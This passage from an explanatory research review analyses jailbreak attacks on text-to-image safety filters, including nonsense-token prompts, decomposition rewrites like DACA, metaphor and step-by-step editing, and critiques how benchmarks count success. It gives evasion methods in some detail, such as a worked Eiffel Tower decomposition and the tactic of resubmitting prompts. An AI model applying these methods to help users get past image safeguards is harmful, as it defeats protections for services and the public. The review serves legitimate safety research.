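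The attack also had trouble producing specific people. Its prompts had to leave out the target's name, and a prompt meant to produce Joe Biden often produced Barack Obama. Apparently, a prompt's embedding can be close enough to the target's to convey the kind of person but not the specific individual.

Ring-A-Bell, by contrast, mainly targeted models from which developers had tried to erase a concept, to test whether the concept was really gone. To represent a lighthouse, for example, it would take pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether they mention one, subtract the embedding without the lighthouse from the embedding with it, and average the differences. Adding this average to another prompt's embedding gives a target for the search.

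Adding Stable Diffusion's image checker cut the attack's success rate on the concept-erased model from 35.79 to 9.47 percent. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video service Gen-2 blocked nearly all the original Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity. The prompts got through only after Hsu and colleagues changed their explicit words. So at least the automatic version of the attack was already weak against text filters in 2023.

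### How newer filters catch nonsense

A string that gets past a word list may look suspicious to a filter that checks the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that all but four of the attacks on safeguards in their survey produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar detector could catch. The other four used a language model to write the prompts. However, rejecting ungrammatical prompts would also block the many ordinary users who type lists of keywords instead of sentences.

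GuardT2I, a defence in the same survey, avoids some of this by using a language model to turn an ungrammatical prompt into ordinary language, then applying a word list and a classifier to the result. If the model correctly turns a nonsense string into "a lighthouse on a cliff", even a simple word list can block the prompt.

Jin and colleagues measured how well different prompt checkers detect MMA-Diffusion's prompts, both in their original form and after removing every word that isn't in the dictionary. The following table gives the percentage that each checker caught.

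| Prompt checker | Original MMA prompts | Without non-words |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| DistilBERT text checker (small classifier) | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.5 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 87.5 |

GPT-4o caught 99.1 percent of the original prompts, but only 87.5 percent after the invented words were removed. The invented words probably made the attacks easier to detect. Removing them may also have removed some of the harmful meaning, in which case part of the decline isn't a failure of the filter. GPT-4o still caught most of the cleaned prompts, so it can't have been relying on invented words alone.

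GPT-4o also blocked 54.8 percent of the harmless prompts in the benchmark, which makes its result less impressive. A filter that blocks so many harmless prompts will catch most attacks of any kind. The DistilBERT classifier blocked only 2.2 percent of harmless prompts and caught more of the cleaned MMA prompts than GPT-4o did. Catching this kind of attack evidently doesn't require a large language model, even if one does it well.

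Jin and colleagues also ran the attacks against complete systems, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt checker and a separate image checker. Across seven generators, 0.50 to 0.75 percent of the 400 Ring-A-Bell prompts got through, compared with 4.25 to 5.25 percent for MMA-Diffusion and 6.75 to 8.25 percent for SneakyPrompt.

The researchers attribute Ring-A-Bell's poor result to random tokens, which a language model can easily detect, but that is probably only part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on concept-erased models don't need to hide blocked words, because those models have no explicit text filter. Hsu and colleagues found on commercial services that many Ring-A-Bell prompts contain explicit words, which would get them detected even in a grammatical sentence. SneakyPrompt does try to avoid the filter, so its result is better evidence that nonsense itself has become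 a handicap.

### Do invented words work on newer text encoders?

A nonsense string depends on quirks of the encoder it was designed for, though similar encoders seem to share many of them. When Yang, Gao and colleagues gave SDXL the prompts they had developed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 73.70 percent produced at least one explicit image in four tries. They suggest that the models' text encoders had learned similar embeddings from similar data. But both models use CLIP, so the result doesn't show whether such prompts would transfer to a model that uses T5 or another language model as its encoder. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* raised that question in 2022 about the T5-based Imagen, and there is still little evidence to answer it.

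The benchmark by Jin and colleagues offers an indirect hint. It used GPT-4o to judge what proportion of the generated images matched the original prohibited prompts. From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer FLUX.1-dev, the proportion fell from 58.42 to 48.82 percent for MMA-Diffusion and rose from 30.09 to 46.85 percent for SneakyPrompt, so both attacks still worked on the newer model. However, FLUX.1 uses CLIP alongside T5, so the invented words may be working through CLIP, and the prompts also contain ordinary words that any encoder can handle. A proper test would replace a single word with an invented one and compare the images from a CLIP-only generator with those from a generator that has no CLIP encoder.

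*Follow the Flow* (2025) examined how the encoders of several image models store the meaning of a prompt. CLIP puts most of it into a single summary token, while T5 and Gemma, a language model from Google, spread it over many tokens. A string that resembles "lighthouse" in CLIP's summary may therefore have quite different embeddings in T5. This is an inference from how the encoders work rather than a result from testing invented words, and T5 could well have its own peculiarities that attackers could exploit.

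SneakyPrompt remains a common point of comparison. *CollageAttack* (2026) includes it in tests on five image models, including GPT-Image-2. But attackers now have an alternative that doesn't depend on one encoder's peculiarities. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used metaphor and context to get prompts past the filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The same prompts still succeeded more than half the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with the same filters. The researchers attribute the modest drop in success to differences in how well the models infer an unstated meaning. Better language understanding in the generator can help this kind of attack.

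## How can a decomposed and rewritten prompt pass a filter?

A rewriting attack works when the generator correctly follows an ordinary description, whereas a nonsense-token attack works when the text encoder treats an invented string like a real word. The rewritten prompts are fluent, so a test for gibberish won't catch them, and they avoid the words that a filter looks for. They can still produce a prohibited image, because a prompt checker examines words and the harm may lie only in the picture that harmless parts make together. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that defences that handled explicit prompts reasonably well did worse on prompts without the telltale words.

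### A worked example with the Eiffel Tower

Suppose a service bans pictures of the Eiffel Tower. The prompt "the Eiffel Tower on a sunny day" has no chance, so a user writes this instead:

"A very tall tower of brown iron latticework stands on four arched legs, which curve inward and merge as they rise. It has three viewing platforms. A long lawn leads up to it, and the streets nearby have cream stone buildings with grey roofs."

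After the decomposition, each part of the description has an innocent explanation, and the prompt contains nothing for a word list to block. Adding "tower" to the list would also block requests for water towers and church towers. A small classifier checks the whole prompt, but it was trained on examples of banned prompts. If most of those name the Eiffel Tower, a prompt that only describes it will look more like an ordinary request for a city scene.

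| Part of the description | What else it could describe |
|---|---|
| A tall tower of iron latticework | A radio mast or an electricity pylon |
| Four arched legs that merge as they rise | A monument or a fairground ride |
| Three viewing platforms | A modern observation tower |
| A lawn and cream stone buildings with grey roofs | Part of almost any large French city |

A filter can miss a decomposed prompt if it scores each part separately instead of combining the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a prompt is about the Eiffel Tower are 1 to 1,000, and that each of the four parts is 10 times as common in descriptions of the Eiffel Tower as in other prompts. One part alone raises the odds to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent, which is too low to justify blocking the prompt. If the parts are independent, all four together multiply the odds by 10,000, to 10 to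 1, a probability of about 91 percent, which is high enough to justify blocking it.

The generator has to combine the parts into a single picture. It may infer that they describe the Eiffel Tower, because few other structures fit the whole description and its training data presumably included many photographs of the tower. But it doesn't have to, because a model that draws the latticework, legs and platforms in the right places will produce something very like the tower even if nothing in the system connects the description with the name. Decomposition is therefore less demanding than the lighthouse riddle, which fails unless some part of the system infers the subject.

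The rewrite leaves out the tower's proportions and the pattern of its ironwork, so the result may look more like Tokyo Tower, which also has a lattice frame and four legs. It will satisfy someone who wants any impressive iron tower but may not be a convincing picture of Paris. An image checker is also most likely to recognize and block the most accurate pictures.

### The Divide-and-Conquer Attack

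The best-known automated version is the Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which Deng and Chen presented in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023). It targeted DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6, whose filters used language models and could reject meaningless prompts as well as harmful ones.

DACA uses a language model to split the requested scene into visual components, reword the components that might trigger a filter, and join everything into fluent text. Deng and Chen first tried to do all this in one step, but the results were worse for complicated scenes. DACA writes its prompts without contacting the image service, so there is no series of failed attempts for the service to detect. With GPT-4 as the writer, a rewrite cost about 3.5 cents.

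The test began with 100 sensitive prompts, about 20 in each of five categories. The filters of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney consistently rejected all of them. Six language models then produced a total of 3,600 rewrites, and Deng and Chen submitted each one to DALL·E 3 once. For Midjourney, they used only 25 of GPT-4's rewrites, five from each category. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that passed.

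| Category | DALL·E 3, average for six language models | DALL·E 3, GPT-4's rewrites | Midjourney V6, GPT-4's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 81 | 86 | 80 |
| Gore | 57 | 65 | 60 |
| Crime | 77 | 92 | 60 |
| Discrimination | 70 | 87 | 80 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 44 | 40 |
| All categories | 64 | 75 | 64 |

A stronger language model can help an attacker rewrite prompts to pass a filter, even if the image generator stays the same. Qwen-Max did best, getting 76.6 percent of its rewrites past DALL·E 3's filter, slightly more than GPT-4. GPT-4 did about 20 percentage points better than its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Qwen-Max did about 30 points better than the smaller Qwen-14B.

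Deng and Chen suggest that Midjourney's lower rate reflects stricter checking, but a sample of 25 is too small to tell. With 16 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 80 percent.

These figures are all bypass rates, not attack success rates, and they come from 2023 and 2024 systems, so they are a poor guide to current products. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DACA succeeded with only 2 to 6 percent of sexual prompts on three newer commercial systems.

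Sexual content had the lowest bypass rate with all six writers. Deng and Chen attribute this to the services' stricter rules for it. Another likely reason is that some subjects are harder to split up. A ban on pictures of chess matches would be easy to evade by describing two seated people and a chequered board, because the match consists of how these things relate. A ban on the colour red would be much harder to evade, because a description of a red object's parts would still include the colour. Violence can likewise be split into acceptable parts more easily than nudity can. The images give this explanation some support, since those of violence, crime and discrimination matched the original requests better than those of gore and sexual content. Deng and Chen attribute that difference to a breakdown too coarse for small sensitive details.

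They also tested whether a service could expose a rewrite by summarizing it before checking it. They describe the tests only briefly, but more than 95 percent of the summaries still passed. Length was evidently not the main thing hiding the request. A summary of harmless descriptions may also be harmless, unless the summarizing model identifies what the descriptions depict together.

### Why the same prompt can pass once and fail later

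An ordinary classifier gives the same result every time it receives the same text, so SneakyPrompt's successful prompts kept passing the text filters. A language model used as a filter can be less consistent, because it usually picks each word of its answer at random, weighted by probability. If "allow" has a 90 percent probability for some prompt, the filter will block that prompt about one time in ten.

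A full service has other sources of variation. DALL·E 3's safeguards include a step that transforms the prompt, so later checks may receive different text each time. An image checker may also block one version of the picture and pass the next.

To measure this, Deng and Chen selected 180 rewrites and submitted each to DALL·E 3 another 10 times. Between 78 and 98 percent of these attempts passed, depending on which language model wrote the prompts. Half the rewrites passed every time, and all passed at least 6 times out of 10. For sexual content, 70 to 95 percent of attempts passed, compared with 23 to 45 percent in the first test.

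The researchers had chosen these rewrites for the quality of the images they produced the first time, which excluded the failures. The increase therefore doesn't mean that repetition weakens the filter. But if passing had been mostly luck, the selected rewrites would have done no better on later attempts than the whole group did on its first. Most of the variation must come from the wording, and a smaller part from chance.

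Chance probably affects a filter's decision most when the prompt's meaning is unclear. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, language models estimated the probability that a prompt had sexual content. GPT-5's average estimate was 0.83 for explicit prompts, 0.02 for harmless ones and 0.35 for metaphorical rewrites. Claude Opus 4.5's average for the metaphorical rewrites was 0.47. A filter has to turn such an estimate into a yes or no, so a small fluctuation can reverse the decision when the estimate is close to the cut-off.

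When a filter's verdict on the same prompt varies, users can get past even a strict filter by resubmitting the prompt. Suppose a filter blocks a certain prompt 90 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A company can reduce this risk by limiting repeated attempts, or by storing the first verdict and applying it whenever someone resubmits the same text.

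### Other kinds of rewriting

Perceptual substitution replaces a prohibited thing with a harmless one that looks similar, much as someone might get around a ban on ice cream by asking for a scoop of mashed potato in a cone. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, tested an automated version with 1,000 prompts on six image models. Sexual content was again the hardest category for OpenAI's systems. About 57 percent of those prompts passed on DALL·E 2 and 61 percent on DALL·E 3, compared with 78 to 99.5 percent in the other four categories. (The researchers call this an attack success rate, but their definition makes it a bypass rate.)

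Some of these pictures may not break the rules. The image in the ice cream example shows mashed potato, and whether that is a violation depends on whether the ban covers what a picture depicts or what viewers will think it depicts. What viewers will think is usually what matters to a service worried about shocking or misleading images.

Metaphor describes what the subject is like instead of what it looks like. The metaphor study compares it to the party game Taboo, in which one player describes a thing without naming it and another guesses. Its example for an airplane is "a flying steel giant that carries many people". A generator that drew this literally would produce a metal giant in the sky, so such a prompt depends much more on inference than the description of the Eiffel Tower does.

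Other attacks spread a request over several messages, each asking for a small change to the picture so far. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known of these in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*. They took 150 requests that four commercial services had all refused and turned them into 1,070 sequences of edits. Three human annotators judged the results. The attack produced a harmful image in 27.6 percent of cases on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 32.5 percent on Gemini 1.5, 54.8 percent on GPT-4V and 62.3 percent on GPT-4o.

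These figures count harmful images rather than prompts that passed, so they are stronger evidence than DACA's bypass rates. But only 19.3 percent of the prompts dealt purely with pictures. The rest asked for written slogans, which are presumably easier to build piece by piece than a realistic scene. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to safeguards that focused on the latest message instead of the whole conversation, and on the request instead of the resulting picture. The filter makes the same mistake here as in the Eiffel Tower example, although the harmless parts are now separate messages.

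An image can also be harmful when its scene and its text are each harmless alone. For example, a sign that reads "Please hug me" beside a cactus encourages people to do something that would hurt them. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, wrote 1,400 prompts for such combinations. Across nine image models, between 7 and 69 percent of the images were unsafe.

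Counting only images that got past OpenAI's filters, DALL·E 3 had a rate of 68 percent and the older DALL·E 2 had a rate of only 25 percent. The researchers link such differences to how well the models write legible text in a picture, so here the more capable generator was also less safe. The percentages are approximate because the automated judge agreed with human labels only about 74 percent of the time. Still, existing filters failed on these prompts even when they could recognize harmful text or a harmful picture alone.

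### The trade-off between concealment and accuracy

In the Eiffel Tower example, every detail that helps the generator also helps a filter that combines details. If the user leaves out the viewing platforms and the Parisian surroundings, the invented odds fall from 10:1 to 1:10, and even this kind of filter will probably let the prompt through. But the generator is also much more likely to draw something else, because many things fit the description of a tower of iron latticework on four arched legs. Rewrites that move further from the original wording look safer but produce the intended image less reliably.

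In an example from DACA, Deng and Chen sent one rewrite to DALL·E 3 a sentence at a time and used CLIP to compare each picture with the original request. The similarity gradually rose as they added sentences. They also compared the similarity scores from their main tests with 0.274, the average for 100 harmless prompts and their pictures. Images from the repeated rewrites came close to or exceeded this average, while images from the single attempts scored lower.

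That result is less reassuring for an attacker than it sounds, since the repeated rewrites were the ones that had already produced good images. CLIP is also a weak test for scenes whose harm depends on who is doing what to whom. It behaves like a bag-of-words model, so it may give a high score to an image with the right people and things in the wrong relationship.

Jin and colleagues tested perceptual substitution and DACA against complete systems, alongside the nonsense-token attacks. The ranges below cover the same seven image generators.

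| Attack | Prompts that passed both filters | Images that matched the original request |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion (nonsense tokens) | 4–5% | 47–68% |
| SneakyPrompt (word replacement) | 7–8% | 30–47% |
| Perceptual substitution | 50–52% | 37–48% |
| DACA (decomposition) | 54–59% | 30–44% |

DACA's prompts passed the filters more than ten times as often as MMA-Diffusion's, but its images were considerably less likely to match the request. Perceptual substitution, which changes only certain words, passed slightly less often than DACA, and its images matched the request somewhat better on most of the generators. Moving away from the original wording tends to make the images less accurate, though a less accurate attack isn't always harder to detect, since SneakyPrompt did badly on both measures.

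The metaphor study found a similar trade-off between getting past filters and overcoming the generator's own safeguards. Only 5 percent of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, which tend to be explicit, passed a small text classifier, compared with 33 percent of DACA's. The researchers then removed the filter and used a version of Stable Diffusion that steers away from prohibited subjects as it generates. Against this safeguard, Ring-A-Bell produced prohibited images 75 percent of the time and DACA 39 percent. An explicit prompt pushes the image toward its subject more strongly than a roundabout description does, and some of that push can survive the safeguard.

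The metaphorical prompts seemed to avoid the trade-off, with 94 percent passing the classifier and 60 percent succeeding against the safeguard inside the generator. But the comparison with DACA was uneven, because the metaphor attack could try several candidate prompts for each request and learn from the results, while DACA received no feedback.

Another experiment in the study helps to separate these effects. It used both a text filter and an image filter, and DACA produced a prohibited image 27 percent of the time. When the researchers kept their selection process but had a language model write the prompts without first working out a metaphor and a context, the rate was 66 percent. Adding both raised it to 81 percent. The metaphors do seem to help, but much of the advantage over DACA probably comes from trying several prompts and keeping the best. (The two attacks also used different language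 models as writers.)

Even a successful metaphorical prompt doesn't work every time. When the researchers gave identical prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX with different random starting noise, only some of the images showed prohibited content. The results vary because the prompt leaves so much unstated, and the generator doesn't always fill in the missing details the same way.

Adding detail to a roundabout prompt can make it more accurate, but also makes it longer. Huang and colleagues found that DACA's rewrites sometimes exceeded 1,000 tokens, while a typical unsafe prompt had a few dozen. DACA's bypass rate was 30 percent on DALL·E 2, which accepted at most 1,000 tokens, and 2 percent on the Chinese model Hunyuan, which accepted at most 256. The researchers attribute both low rates to the length limits, so the rates are weak evidence of the filters' quality. A prompt that fits within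 the limit may still be too complicated for an older generator, while newer ones can handle more detail before the picture becomes incoherent.

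## How do benchmarks count a successful attack?

In tests by Jin and colleagues, DACA's prompts got past the filters roughly seven times as often as SneakyPrompt's. But when the researchers counted only images that a judge found harmful, SneakyPrompt did better on five of the seven generators and tied on a sixth. Which attack looks stronger depends on what counts as a success, how many images each prompt may produce, and the starting prompts. Published figures differ in all three respects.

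### Passing the filters and producing the image

Jin and colleagues report the bypass rate, the attack success rate, and a human-verified success rate, which counts only the successes that human annotators also find harmful. They also report an alignment score, which is the share of generated images that match the original, prohibited request.

The attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

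attack success rate = P(prompt passes the filters) × P(image is harmful, given that the prompt passed)

If a service bans lighthouses and 60 of 100 adversarial prompts get through, but only 15 of those 60 produce a lighthouse, the attack success rate is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 15 percent. An attack that gets only 15 of 100 prompts through has the same success rate if all 15 produce a lighthouse.

The results for FLUX.1-dev, one of the generators that Jin and colleagues tested, come close to these two extremes. Each attack had 400 prompts.

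| Attack | Passed both filters | Of these, judged harmful | Attack success rate | Human-verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 17 | 17 (100%) | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33 | 33 (100%) | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| Perceptual substitution | 203 | 13 (6.4%) | 3.25% | 2.75% |
| DACA | 216 | 19 (8.8%) | 4.75% | 4.50% |

More than half of DACA's prompts bypassed the safety filter, but the judge rated over 90 percent of the resulting images harmless. Most of the attacks that a bypass rate counts as successes therefore did not give the attacker a harmful image. The abstract of Deng and Chen's paper on DACA nevertheless calls its bypass rates "success rates".

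The 100 percent figures are harder to believe. The judge rated every image that passed as harmful for MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell, on all seven generators. An image can be harmful without matching the request, but a perfect score in all 21 combinations is surprising. The gap between these attacks and the fluent ones may be smaller than it appears in the table.

The second probability has to be measured only on images that passed the filters. About 39 percent of DACA's images on FLUX.1-dev matched the original request. Multiplying this by the bypass rate of 54 percent would give a success rate of 21 percent, more than four times the real one, because the alignment score counts images whether or not they passed. The image checker tends to block the most accurate images, so the rest aren't representative. The judge may also rate an image harmless even though it resembles the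 request.

### Does the image have to match the request?

Jin and colleagues include alignment in their definition of a jailbreak but leave it out of their formula for the attack success rate, so an image of a banned windmill counts as a success even if the request was for a lighthouse. *PC²* (2026), a study of politically controversial images, uses the same name for a much stricter measure. An attack succeeds only if the system generates an image, the image keeps the political meaning of the original request, and the intended public figure is recognizable. An attack success rate of 20 percent would be more impressive under this definition than under Jin and colleagues' formula.

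Automatic measures of alignment can also disagree. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o and BLIP, a smaller model that scores how well a text fits a picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GPT-4o rated 58 percent of MMA-Diffusion's images as matching the request, compared with 37 percent for the next best attack. BLIP ranked MMA-Diffusion fourth of five and Ring-A-Bell first. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to whether the attacker got the intended picture.

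### What human verification adds

Jin and colleagues include an attack in the human-verified rate only if the automatic judge and the annotators both count it as a success. This removes some errors. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the judge counted two successes for Ring-A-Bell, and the annotators rejected both. But the human-verified rate can never be higher than the automatic one, and both rates leave out harmful images that the judge missed.

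Annotators also need a rule for doubtful cases. Jin and colleagues had five people label each image independently and took the majority's answer, with a group discussion if there was no majority. Kharlapenko and colleagues had members of their own team use a three-level scale (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation). They counted only explicit violations, which makes their success rates lower than if they had also counted borderline cases.

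Annotators agree much more about some subjects than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, but only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, hate and suicide. A human-verified rate for hateful images is therefore much less reliable than one for nudity, even when the same people produced both. The annotators for *PC²* reached 0.84 on a trial set of 20 images, but their task was narrower, and they had already labelled another 20 images and written shared guidelines based on their disagreements.

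### How repeated tries raise the success rate

Because results vary from one image to the next, many studies generate several images for each prompt and count the prompt as successful if at least one image is. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) uses the name ASR-N for this measure, where N is the number of images. If each image succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

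success within N tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each image independently has a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of four images succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. With ten images, it is about 40 percent. For the same attack on the same system, a study that counts each image separately could report 5 percent, while a study that counts any success in four images could report 18.5 percent.

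The images from one prompt are rarely independent, though. Suppose that 5 prompts out of 100 always produce a lighthouse and the other 95 never do. The success rate per image is 5 percent, and the rate within any number of tries is also 5 percent. If the rate per image is still 5 percent but no prompt succeeds more than once in four tries, the rate within four tries is 20 percent. Real attacks fall between these extremes. When Deng and Chen resubmitted DACA's prompts, the wording mattered more than chance in getting past the filters, so the formula probably overstates how much repeated tries help.

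Nobody can reliably convert a rate per prompt into a rate per image without the underlying data. Kharlapenko and colleagues give both for one run of an earlier attack, in which 5 of 75 prompts (6.7 percent) produced a violation but only 2.9 percent of the images were violations. In their own attack, they generate three images per prompt and count the prompt as successful if any image succeeds. They point out that the published success rates for DALL·E 3 are based on different denominators, categories and judges.

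Success within several tries is closer to the risk from a persistent user, because someone who wants a single prohibited picture can keep trying. The success rate per image is better for estimating how many harmful pictures a given number of attempts will produce.

Extra tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues estimated that their automatic judge wrongly flagged about 9 percent of harmless images. If such mistakes are independent, a set of four harmless images has a 31 percent chance of producing at least one false success. The team saw this problem in a related measure, the worst result to expect from a batch of prompts. For shocking images, it came close to 100 percent in batches of 200 prompts, even with their strongest safeguard. They attributed much of this to false alarms and reported only the results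 for batches of 25 in the main paper.

### Where the test prompts come from

Schramowski and colleagues also created I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which became one of the most widely used sets of test prompts. Deng and Chen built the much smaller VBCDE to test DACA, and Jin and colleagues drew on both sets for their benchmark. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) asked the public to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted its prompts into unusually fine categories. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on several tasks, only one of which is generating an image from text.

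| Prompt set | Size | Source | Categories | Did people check the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 prompts | Stable Diffusion users | 7 | No |
| VBCDE | 100 prompts | A language model, with filtering | 5 | Jin and colleagues relabelled it later |
| JailbreakDiffBench | 3,750 harmful, 10,000 harmless and 2,000 adversarial prompts | Earlier sets and online platforms | 9 | Yes, five annotators |
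| Adversarial Nibbler | 1,518 prompt-image pairs in the first round | Volunteers | 4 | Yes, five trained raters per pair |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 6,432 prompts | Earlier sets and GPT-4o | 6, with 14 subcategories | Yes, after GPT-4o had assigned them |
| UniSAFE | 6,802 items, including 781 text-to-image prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 for images, with 15 subcategories | Experts filtered the items |

The number of rewrites tested is, by itself, a poor guide to how precise a result is. DACA's 3,600 rewrites, for example, all came from the same 100 prompts. If one of those prompts is easy to disguise, dozens of rewrites may succeed for the same reason. VBCDE has a big advantage because DALL·E 3 and Midjourney refused every original prompt, so when a rewrite passes, the rewording is probably the reason. In a set that nobody has tested this way, some of the originals might have passed too.

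The mix of prompt categories can also change the overall success rate. Using GPT-4's rewrites, DACA got 86 percent of violent prompts and 44 percent of sexual ones past DALL·E 3. At those rates, a set with equal numbers of both would average 65 percent, and one with four sexual prompts for every violent one would average about 52 percent. Such imbalances are common. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), Adversarial Nibbler grew to 6,105 prompts over four rounds, 3,748 of them unique, with eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem in UniSAFE by weighting every category equally in the final score.

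### The audit of I2P

To build I2P, Schramowski and colleagues entered 26 search terms into Lexica, a collection of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion, and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each term. Lexica found images by comparing their CLIP embeddings with the search term's, so a prompt could enter the set because its picture vaguely resembled the term. The search terms also determined each prompt's category. They then generated ten images per prompt and used two classifiers to estimate how often the results were inappropriate, but nobody checked the labels by hand.

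Jin and colleagues later had annotators relabel the 4,703 prompts in I2P. The annotators judged 36.3 percent of them to be safe or irrelevant and put another 35.1 percent under copyright infringement, a category that I2P doesn't have. The share labeled sexual fell from 17.7 to 2.6 percent, and the share labeled harassment fell from 13.3 to 0.1 percent. Jin and colleagues kept 1,335 of the prompts for their own benchmark.

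Harmless prompts in a benchmark distort both kinds of success rate. On a set in which 36.3 percent of the prompts are harmless, a perfect filter that blocks every prohibited prompt and no others would have a bypass rate of 36.3 percent and look rather weak. Harmless prompts lower the attack success rate, however, because they contain no prohibited content for the attacker to get past the filter. An attack that works on 20 percent of the truly prohibited prompts would score only about 13 percent on the whole set.

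The audit is a little unfair to I2P, however. Schramowski and colleagues wanted to know how often Stable Diffusion produces inappropriate images from text people really type, including text with nothing wrong in it. An automatic text classifier flagged only 1.5 percent of the prompts as toxic, but image classifiers flagged 39 percent of the images as inappropriate. Even allowing for false alarms, many harmless-looking prompts must have produced inappropriate images. A "safe" prompt therefore isn't necessarily a mistake when researchers use I2P to test the generator, but it is one when they use I2P as a list of requests that a filter should block or an attack has to disguise.

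Two other prompt sets share I2P's weakness. The same annotators found that 371 of 500 prompts from the message board 4chan were safe or irrelevant, as were 1,101 of 2,020 from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. Jin and colleagues had selected the DiffusionDB prompts for their high scores on an automatic measure of harmfulness.

Other researchers have dealt with I2P's problems by using only part of it:

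- *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that Midjourney's filter would have blocked 34 percent of the prompts. It recommends only about 1,100 for adversarial testing, namely those that avoid the filter and produce inappropriate images at least half the time.
- *PromptGuard* (2025) leaves out the sexual prompts because of their quality and reclassifies others because of incorrect labels.
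- *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses 220 prompts from a subset whose images a previous study had already flagged.

Results reported "on I2P" can come from very different sets of prompts. A subset of prompts that have already produced harmful images will give a higher success rate than the full set.

### Prompts from volunteers and language models

In the first round of Adversarial Nibbler, in 2023, volunteers typed prompts and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They could submit any harmful image they found, paired with its prompt. Of the 214 people who tried this, 88 submitted something, and one person contributed about 37 percent of the pairs. The submitted pairs are all apparent successes, so they don't show how often such prompts work. The volunteers tried about ten times as many different prompts as they submitted.

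Quaye and colleagues then had five professional raters examine each pair. Each pair was supposed to combine a safe prompt with an unsafe image, but the raters judged that only about 31 percent did. They considered the prompt itself unsafe in many of the others, and in some they saw nothing wrong with the image. Agreement again depended on the subject. The volunteers reported sexual imagery in 821 pairs, and at least three raters reported it in 769. The volunteers reported stereotypes and bias in 407 pairs, but at least three raters reported them in only 3.

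The professional raters may be wrong about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and note that the raters were probably a less diverse group than the volunteers. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) examined the disagreement between the two groups in a sample of the pairs that leans toward ambiguous cases. In 36 percent of the sampled pairs, the volunteer had called the image unsafe and every professional rater had called it safe. A benchmark that requires a majority of trained raters to call an image unsafe will leave out nearly all such cases, so a system can score well without improving on them.

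UniSAFE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most of the writing. The model placed a prohibited element in an ordinary scene, then turned that scene into a text prompt, an image edit, a combination of two images and a series of edits, so that tasks could be compared on the same subject. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the three judges, and another Gemini 2.5 model was among the systems tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro might write prompts that related models handle unusually well or badly, or judge their images differently. Lee and colleagues had experts filter the items and found that the judges' average severity scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.962). This makes biased judging less of a worry but doesn't rule out bias in the prompts.

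### The selection effect in T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt to fix two faults of earlier sets, imprecise labels and prompts that often failed to produce anything risky. They based its 14 subcategories on the policies of seven image services and technology companies, and proceeded in six steps:

1. They gathered 12,251 prompts from earlier sets and from GPT-4o, which supplied most of those on copyright and illegal activities.
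2. Language models rewrote the prompts in a clearer and more uniform style.
3. The researchers removed prompts that were too similar to others.
4. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more subcategories, and people checked its choices.
5. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX each generated two images per prompt, and people discarded the prompts whose images didn't show the intended content.
6. People recorded which visible details made the remaining images risky.

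This left 6,432 prompts. They are much easier to read than I2P's. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is 86, compared with 2,587 for I2P's. They are also easy to detect, since a list of keywords taken mostly from the set itself caught 92.9 percent of them. Most are open requests, so on their own they test whether a model will draw prohibited content, not whether it can follow a disguised description. To test jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues used them as starting points for DACA and other attacks.

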